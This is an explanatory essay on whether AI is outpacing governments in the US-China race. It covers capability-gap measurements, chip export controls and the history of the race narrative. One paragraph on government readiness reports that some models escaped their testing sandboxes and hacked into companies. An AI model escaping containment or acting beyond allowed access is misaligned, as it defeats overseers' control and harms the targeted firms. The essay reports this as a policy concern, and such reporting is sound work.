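# AI and the US-China technology race: is AI advancing faster than governments are ready for?

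## What does it mean to say that AI is winning the race and governments are not ready?

Nearly all of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) are in the United States or China, and people in Washington commonly describe the contest between the two countries as a race. In the summer of 2023, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote an article for *Foreign Policy* magazine about who was winning, a question officials kept asking them. They answered, "Artificial intelligence is winning, and we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quoted this answer in 2026.

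The article, "AI Is Winning the AI Race", belonged to an issue on "The Scramble for AI". The issue's lead essay, CNAS's *AI's Gatekeepers Aren't Prepared for What's Coming* (2023), came out on 19 June. According to a Foreign Policy newsletter introducing the issue, the two pieces advised policymakers that whether the United States will stay ahead of China might be the wrong question, and that a better one is how to make catastrophic AI-related accidents less likely when the two countries deal with each other. A hypothetical example is a military system that misreads a radar signal during a standoff at sea. The magazine's contents page, *Foreign Policy The Magazine* (2023), gives the subtitle of "AI Is Winning the AI Race" as "Success isn't just staying ahead of China". The word "just" leaves room for staying ahead as one part of success.

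Writers at the Carnegie Endowment (2019) had already found it "far from clear" what winning in AI would mean for a country, although they also called American leadership imperative. Cuéllar and Sheehan went further, describing a race between the technology and the people who have to govern it. But in the summer of 2026, CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the United States and Europe, was still asking which country is winning.

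Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment. According to its *Matt Sheehan* page, he researches China's AI industry and technology policy, reads Mandarin, and worked in China from 2010 to 2016. Cuéllar, who wrote the 2023 article with him, was then Carnegie's president and a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. In August 2026, as Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026) reported, he left for a newly created post as chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies. In Anthropic's announcement he said that "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances", which is closer to the language of a race than the article was. Cuéllar now works for a competitor in that race, but the claim predates his job by three years and concerns matters that other people can check.

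### The technology and the companies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training gradually adjusts those numbers until the model does well at predicting text or completing tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford centre for international security, describes such models as able to handle images, audio, video and computer code as well as language. This breadth is awkward for governments because no single ministry or regulator covers a model that can draft a letter, tutor a child and look for security holes in a bank's software.

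Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* names OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the leading American developers. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a conversation recorded in the summer of 2026, the security scholar Colin Kahl singled out new models from Z.ai and Moonshot as very impressive. Paul Scharre, who wrote the lead essay in the *Foreign Policy* issue, likened the contest to the nuclear race. One large difference is that the American government built the first atomic bombs and knew what they could do, whereas companies build frontier AI models, so a government starts out knowing less than the firm it may want to regulate.

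Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a congressional hearing that compute is "the single most important input to winning", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model or train one for longer, which has tended to produce more capable models. Each answer a model gives also uses compute, so the supply of chips limits how many people or automated agents can use the model at once.

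Chips are also physical objects that come from a handful of suppliers. Foreign Policy put Taiwan's share of the world's high-end chips at nearly 90 per cent in 2023. Governments can therefore try to block shipments of chips, even if they can't stop ideas from crossing borders. They do this through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or supplying chips, chipmaking machines or models to another country. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Janet Egan, a researcher who has studied the controls, told TIME that limited access to such chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Brookings notes that Chinese developers have adapted by trying to get more out of the compute they have, while the country tries to build nearly every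 part of the chip supply chain at home. Companies on both sides of the debate over the controls have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called them misguided, while Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs, wants them tighter.

AI abilities can also cross a border without any chips being shipped. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Users can alter the model and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model stays on machines that the developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut people off.

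The other route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Someone sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to give similar ones. The copier needs access to the strong model but never sees its weights. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to Chinese labs doing it to American models, and it wants the US government to disrupt the practice.

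### Three claims in one sentence

Cuéllar and Sheehan's answer combines at least two claims, that AI capabilities are rising fast and that institutions are unprepared. Their advice adds a third, that rivalry between the United States and China makes the lack of preparation worse. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim that AI capability is rising is the easiest to test. Researchers can give successive models the same tasks and compare their scores, and the claim would fail if progress stalled for a few years. A stronger version is that AI progress is surprising as well as fast. Karnofsky (2025), in the Carnegie article *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argued that AI no longer has the stable, well-understood limitations it once had, and that many risks that have not yet appeared could do so quickly. If that is right, governments cannot plan by assuming that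 future models will be like today's but slightly better.

Technology can advance quickly without leaving institutions unprepared. Drug regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery because they already had the staff, laws and experience needed to judge vaccines. The claim that America leads is also compatible with the claim that its government is struggling. The CISAC essay makes both claims, stating in its title that America is winning and in its first sentence that it is nearly impossible for policymakers to keep up. The "we" in "we're nowhere near ready" could mean Washington, both governments or everybody. Because the two governments are so different, a fair test has to assess each one separately.

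The claim about rivalry is the hardest to pin down. It does not appear in the famous sentence at all. It comes from the authors' wish to get officials off the question of who is winning, which makes most sense if that question does some harm. There are a few ways it might:

- Politicians may turn down rules for fear of falling behind. Two months before the article, AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) warned that companies and national security figures were increasingly using the race to resist regulation of big technology firms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects later examples, among them Senator Ted Cruz's view that America will beat China by innovating faster, without "European-style regulations".
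- Developers may take less care. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, warn that competition tempts both sides to cut corners on safety.
- The story may make itself true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that China, even if it is not racing now, will feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found Beijing giving safety a higher priority, but with those concerns still entangled in geopolitical competition.

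None of this is conclusive, because a senator who cites China against a bill might have opposed it anyway. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill did not become law, but its failure doesn't show how much the warning contributed. The premise behind such warnings is also disputed. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the argument that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS".

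Rivalry can also make a government better prepared, which complicates Cuéllar and Sheehan's argument. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", the policy researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer, speaking of Washington. Sacks meant this as a criticism, but invoking China can also help a government secure money and legal authority. The chip controls of 2022 gave the American government leverage over the main input to AI, and it is hard to imagine them without China. The Defense Department's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion, while its suppliers were warning about Chinese ambitions. Money for military AI doesn't pay for oversight of AI, but rivalry could still improve readiness in one respect while harming it in another.

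### What a government needs in order to be ready

"Ready" is the vaguest word in the claim. It can be assessed as governance readiness, meaning whether a government has the information, expertise, legal power and means of response to deal with advanced AI in time. This is different from having strict rules. A government with many rules is unready if it doesn't know what the newest models can do, and so is one with excellent laboratories but no authority to act on their findings.

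Information means knowing what models can do, preferably before the public gets them. According to CEPA, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments used for testing, and hacked into companies. A government that first learns of such an event from the developer's announcement depends on the developer for what it knows and when. To have the information itself, it would need to run its own tests, have a right to see the company's, or require companies to report.

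Expertise is the ability to judge that information. Suppose a developer gives officials a report concluding that its new model would give no real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. The officials need a biologist who can tell whether the test questions were hard enough, and someone who knows how to test for abilities the model does not show at first. Without these experts, officials cannot check the company's conclusion. They might accept it when it is wrong, or delay a harmless product.

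Legal power is permission to act on the judgment. SB 1047, for example, would have required companies to safety-test their most powerful models before releasing them. Without such a law, officials worried about an untested model can ask the company to test it, but the company can decline. Power in one area can partly make up for a lack of it in another. Export controls on chips, for instance, let a government slow a foreign developer without knowing much about that developer's models, but they don't affect models already in use at home.

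Response means doing something useful before the harm is done. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in software that most hospitals run. The government knows about the flaw, has experts who understand it, and can legally order a repair. But if hospitals need three months to install the repair and criminals need a week to exploit the flaw, patients are no safer. Delaying the model's release might give hospitals enough time if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once somebody has published the weights, hospitals have to install the repair before anyone who has downloaded them exploits the flaw.

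Response is also the ability that is most dangerous for a government to build late. If risks can emerge as quickly as Karnofsky expects, officials have to hire people, write plans and spend money to prepare for harms that have not happened and may never happen, which is difficult to defend in a budget hearing. Kahl and Mitre recommend starting with crisis simulations, which are fairly cheap and let officials rehearse an AI emergency and find out who would have to call whom.

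## Who is ahead in AI, and by how much?

American companies make the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. The size of the lead is much less clear. In 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese model trails the best American one ranged from under 3 per cent to about ten months, and some of the most widely differing estimates came out within weeks of each other.

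### What the measurements found

The smallest and most quoted figure for the US lead over China is 2.7 per cent. Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), stated in April that the gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by that amount in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503, and Dola-Seed 2.0, from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was rated 1,464 (The Next Web, 2026), a difference of 39 points (Fortune, 2026).

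The 39-point American lead is 2.7 per cent of 1,464, but that percentage means little because the zero on a chess-style scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent even though the models would be exactly as good as before. The lead in points is itself meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, a player with a 39-point lead should win about 56 per cent of games, so users preferred the American model only slightly more often than not. Their preferences have converged since May 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points, which corresponds to winning at least 85 per cent of games.

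Within three weeks of Stanford's report came a very different estimate. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI gave models nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then applied item response theory, a method from the design of exams, which assigns each task a difficulty δ and each model an ability θ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

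P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI worked out which abilities and difficulties best fitted all the results, then looked for the date when American models had reached V4 Pro's ability. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old.

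CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said it probably has a political agenda, but its figure holds up well. CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance, ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. Epoch AI's own tests give nearly the same result, with V4 Pro at 149 points and GPT-5 at 150. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the next leading Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

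Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, estimated the US-China gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October its estimate was about 3 per cent, after DeepSeek released a model called V4.1 Flash, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the percentage, so these figures are hard to assess. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported a larger gap in June, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scoring about 17 per cent higher than GLM-5.2 on an average of tests.

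Another common figure, six to seven months, covers only the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared the two groups on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* later described this as a gap "in intelligence", which is broader than the cybersecurity ability Barry measured.

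The widest recent gap in points comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines about ten tests into an index from 0 to 100. Tom's Hardware reported that in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Four months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and Kimi K3 at 57.

### Why a gap of 3 per cent and a gap of eight months can both be right

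The gap between AI models can be given as a percentage, which compares their scores, or in months, which compares dates. The percentage gap can shrink while the gap in months stays the same, because scores rise more slowly as models approach full marks. Researchers call a test saturated when the best models have nearly reached the top, and Epoch AI notes that this tends to happen within one to three years. On a saturated test, a model that is eight months behind may score only a point or two lower than the leader, or just as high.

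CAISI's results show how much this matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came out a day apart in April 2026, and the distance between them depends almost entirely on the test:

| Test | Task | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics for schools | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 96% | 90% |
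| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | Private | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning puzzles | Partly private | 79% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 71% | 32% |

There is no gap on school mathematics alone, but GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead on CAISI's combined scale, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

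The two tests with private questions both show wide gaps, which can be expected because developers can train on published questions or close copies of them, sometimes unintentionally. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and colleagues looked for this effect in *How far behind are open models* (2026). They set thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. By the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Counting only Chinese open-weight models made almost no difference.

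Some of the gap on private tests may be an artefact of the testing. Testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models slightly badly. OpenAI also had access to part of one of the private tests. But Tveit Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because developers train on the kinds of task that tests contain even when they have never seen the questions. Chinese companies have particular reasons to want high scores on public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article in a newsletter about AI models, points out that Z.ai's results directly affect its share price and its ability to raise money, although it adds that buying data to improve on particular tests is standard in much of the industry. Secrecy can't fully explain the gaps, since the widest one in the table is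 on hacking challenges that anyone can look up.

Rankings based on people's votes can put a different model ahead than tests of hard tasks do. In July, Kimi K3 took first place in an Arena ranking for building web pages, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39 per cent while some American models came close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. Most people can judge whether a web page looks good but not which of two long proofs is correct. The gap can also be wider on longer tasks. *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026), from the Brazilian business magazine Exame, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 to Claude Opus 4.8's 85 on tasks in a computer terminal, but only 13 to 26 on long programming projects.

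An index that combines tests has these problems too, and its scores also depend on the mix of tests its makers choose. In July, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 60 to 57 on the Artificial Analysis index. After Artificial Analysis revised its mix in September, the same models scored 50 and 44, according to results archived by The Code, a newsletter. The gap had doubled without either model changing. Part of the 18-point gap in November must therefore come from the choice of tests. That gap, between scores of 65 and 47, can also be reported as a lead of 38 per cent or a deficit of 28 per cent.

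CAISI looked for an American model about as good and as cheap as V4 Pro, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro scored 51 points higher on CAISI's combined scale and cost less on five of seven tests. A company with a fixed budget might reasonably conclude that there was no American lead at that price, while a government worried about what the most capable model could do would care more about the 460 points.

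All these comparisons also leave out models that developers have built but not released. scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's staff could use a model called Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Fable 5, which scores about the same, reached the public on 9 June. Someone comparing public models that spring would have missed about three and a half months of American progress. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but scaling01 argues that they do less safety testing before release, which would make their delays shorter.

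### Turning points into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to convert one kind of gap into the other. Like CAISI, Epoch AI estimates how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, and puts everything on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. It sets GPT-5 at 150. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, so the conversion is:

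months behind = points behind ÷ 14 × 12

The top Chinese model trails the top American model by about four and a half months, judging by Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026. Claude Fable 5 has the highest American score, 162.5, and Kimi K3 has the highest Chinese score, 157.3. The lag is based on that 5.2-point gap, with 7 points equal to six months.

Comparing release dates shows a similar gap. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, scores between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), from early March. That puts it four and a half to five and a half months behind. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 put the same model only a month and a half behind, largely because office-style tasks and short programming problems made up more than half of that index's weight.

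Converting the score gap into months still gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which would allow a lag of about two and a half to six and a half months even if Fable 5's score were exact. The estimate also depends on how the lag is calculated. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have averaged 8 points and four months behind closed ones since January 2026, but at a rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months.

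The August scores also predate several large American releases, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. If the best American score has only kept to its trend, it should be about 169 in early December. Kimi K3 would then trail by 11.5 points, or ten months. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and each point it scores above Kimi K3 would shorten that gap by nearly a month.

These scores also suggest that the size of the American lead depends on which American companies are compared. In August, Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than any model from Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI, and only OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead of it. By November Google and Meta had passed the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, but results on individual tests are still mixed. On a test of senior engineers' judgment by Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, Anthropic's Claude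 Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent, Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 16.1.

### Which inputs predict the lead

The United States and China each lead on some measures of AI, and the American advantage is largest in compute and money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, about 16 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking three months later, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models. Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, as Business Today reported from the AI Index. The Chinese total leaves out much of the money that comes through the state, so the true ratio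 is smaller.

China leads in patents and papers. It received about 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, compared with 12 per cent for the United States, and published 17.8 per cent of AI research papers, compared with 7.6 per cent. But the United States produced 46 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 and China 41, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. The Next Web also counts energy infrastructure among China's strengths, and reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017.

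Patents are a bad guide to frontier performance. The American share of patents fell from 42.8 per cent in 2015 to 12.1 per cent in 2024, yet American companies built every frontier model after 2023. Paper counts are not much better. Electricity would matter more if China had enough advanced chips to use it, but for now chips seem to be the tighter limit. The effect of the fall in migration is harder to judge, because researchers who arrived years ago still work in American laboratories and any damage would take time to show.

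Compute, and the investment that pays for it, fits the record of who leads better than any other explanation, but it predicts the ranking of countries better than the ranking of individual models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. In the summer of 2025, Alibaba and OpenAI released open-weight models within two weeks of each other. The two were trained with almost the same amount of compute, but Alibaba's scored about 5 points higher. Better methods, training aimed at the tests, or distillation could explain the gap. Two countries are also a very small sample for learning what causes a lead.

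### Closing, steady or widening

The gap has mostly gone up and down over the past three years. Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap grows by a day each day until a strong new Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. Anyone who measures it just after a drop will find that China has nearly caught up. Five days after Kimi K3 came out, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

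The gap did narrow in the first half of 2026, though by less than that. The leading Chinese model was about eight months behind in April, six in June and five in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar change in cybersecurity, where open-weight models were six to ten months behind in 2025 and later four to seven. Tveit Ihle and colleagues found that the gap had been growing since January 2025, but their data end before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released.

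The American lead has probably widened since July. American developers have released several stronger models, and the gap in Artificial Analysis scores has grown by more than the September revision explains. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months. Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure of 3 per cent suggests otherwise, but Artificial Analysis, which publishes its list of tests, had American models ahead by 53 to 44 only weeks earlier.

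The United States is almost certainly ahead, and nearly all the careful measurements fit a lead of four to ten months. Whether that lead is growing or shrinking is much less certain, because one good Chinese release could reverse the trend within a day.

For a government trying to prepare, a forecast of how long Chinese models will take to match today's American ones may be more useful than the backward-looking gap. The forecast is usually longer. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. But a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In tests published by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company's network in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, which is also true of some real small companies.

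## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

The American lead of four to ten months in frontier models matters less if China's leaders mainly want something else, and several specialists on China think they do. They argue that American companies are racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable person. They think the Chinese government cares more about diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use in factories, hospitals and offices. The disagreement is partly about China and partly about what Americans mean by "the race", which has changed at least twice since 2017.

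### How the race story developed

American fears of losing an AI race to China began in July 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition", wants China to build a "first-mover advantage", and aims to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

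Most of the plan is about industry and public services, though. By 2030 the State Council wanted a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. It hoped AI would help with an ageing population, improve medical care and maintain "social stability", and it wanted AI for national defence. None of the targets for 2020, 2025 or 2030 is a machine as capable as a person. The State Council presented the plan as a reaction to other countries, writing that major developed countries already treated AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security.

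Some Americans described a much more dramatic Chinese programme. According to New Yorker reporting recounted by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, gave the race its first full official treatment in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In the executive summary of the commission's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that China was "organized, resourced, and determined to win this contest". They wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in chips and to coordinate export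 controls on chipmaking equipment with its allies. Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, insisted in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "we must win the AI competition" with China. But the summary does not mention AGI, and the commissioners wrote that the race was "not like the space race to the moon". To them, winning meant holding a lasting lead in a technology with uses almost everywhere.

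The chip controls of October 2022 followed some of the commission's advice, and Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, was among the officials behind them. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had named computing, including AI, as one of three families of technology that would matter most in the coming decade. He based his public case on scientific discovery, economic growth and military modernisation. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, describes another motive in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He argues that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a concern that China in particular might get to AGI first and use it to gain "unspecified advantages".

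After the release of ChatGPT, more people in Washington came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in a long essay, "Situational Awareness". He wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build data centres and power supplies. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, the kind of project that Altman had attributed to China seven years before.

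The Trump administration still described AI development as a race, but the goal changed again. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For David Sacks, then the president's AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The Action Plan also compares the contest to the space race, a comparison Schmidt's commission had rejected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's own summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't define the prize.

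### What the lobbying record proves

The most detailed account of how companies have used this story is "When the chips are down" (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu drew on it for her article in Transformer. One of its cruder examples is a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. It read "America Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. When the government asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind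 Chinese competitors.

Anthropic and Nvidia both appeal to the race with China to defend opposite views of the chip controls, and each company's view suits its business. Anthropic argues that without tight controls, China might build powerful AI first. Nvidia argues that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world".

Knowing who funds or profits from an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is false. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essay. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, so he stands to gain if governments take his advice. But somebody who sincerely expected AGI to arrive soon would buy the same shares. The critics have backers too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and it also funded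 two of the research organisations that Liu names as influences on Biden's China policy.

Some of the companies' claims are better supported than others. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* records that OpenAI, in its comments on the Action Plan, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The wording is hostile, but it has a basis in the 2017 plan, in which the State Council set 2030 as its date for reaching world-leading levels. Altman's claim about an AGI Manhattan Project has much weaker support. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there was still no sign of major investment in such a project.

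The lobbying's effect on policy is also hard to show. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the government's support for American AI and its restrictions on China as parallel to the industry's lobbying. Officials may have listened to the companies or reached similar views by reading the same Chinese plan.

In his essay "The most dangerous fiction", Cambridge professor Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, and to turn it into lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that the countries are rivals, and he and Loke call some competition between them inevitable for now. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the same objection: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win."

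In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further, arguing that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none, because abilities keep accumulating. They also argue that moving faster may not produce a lead, because knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI kept quiet about how it had built o1, a model released in September 2024 that worked through problems at length before answering. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Knowledge also spreads through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers trying to copy its models used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with them.

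The point about leaks is well supported, at least for models. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in the most advanced chipmaking machines and in stealth aircraft have lasted decades, because copying them takes factories and practical know-how as well as ideas. Their point about the finish line is weaker. Britain and Germany had no finish line when they competed to build battleships before 1914, but historians still call it a naval race because each country built faster in response to the other. By that standard, the answer depends on whether China is speeding up because of the United States, and towards what.

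### What China's government wants

China's most comprehensive statement of AI strategy is the AI+ Initiative, a programme to get AI into as many industries as possible. According to Liu, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population, much as in the 2017 plan. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in the state newspaper *People's Daily*. Countries gain from technologies like these by using them widely, and a country that adopts them second can still gain a great deal.

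Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the 2023 article on AI winning the race, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in the next five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in its *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), described Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but are not captivated by the idea of AGI. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that an expert at a leading Chinese university similarly said that interest in AGI exists but does not drive Party policy. The expert is unnamed and the account comes from a single meeting, but it matches the published documents.

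Critics of the race story also point to money and computers, but this argument is less convincing. Liu compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has put into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a start-up, and Alibaba, which also says it wants AGI, is far richer. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI investment. Chinese developers also cannot buy as many advanced chips as they would like, so they would spend less than American companies even if they wanted AGI just as badly.

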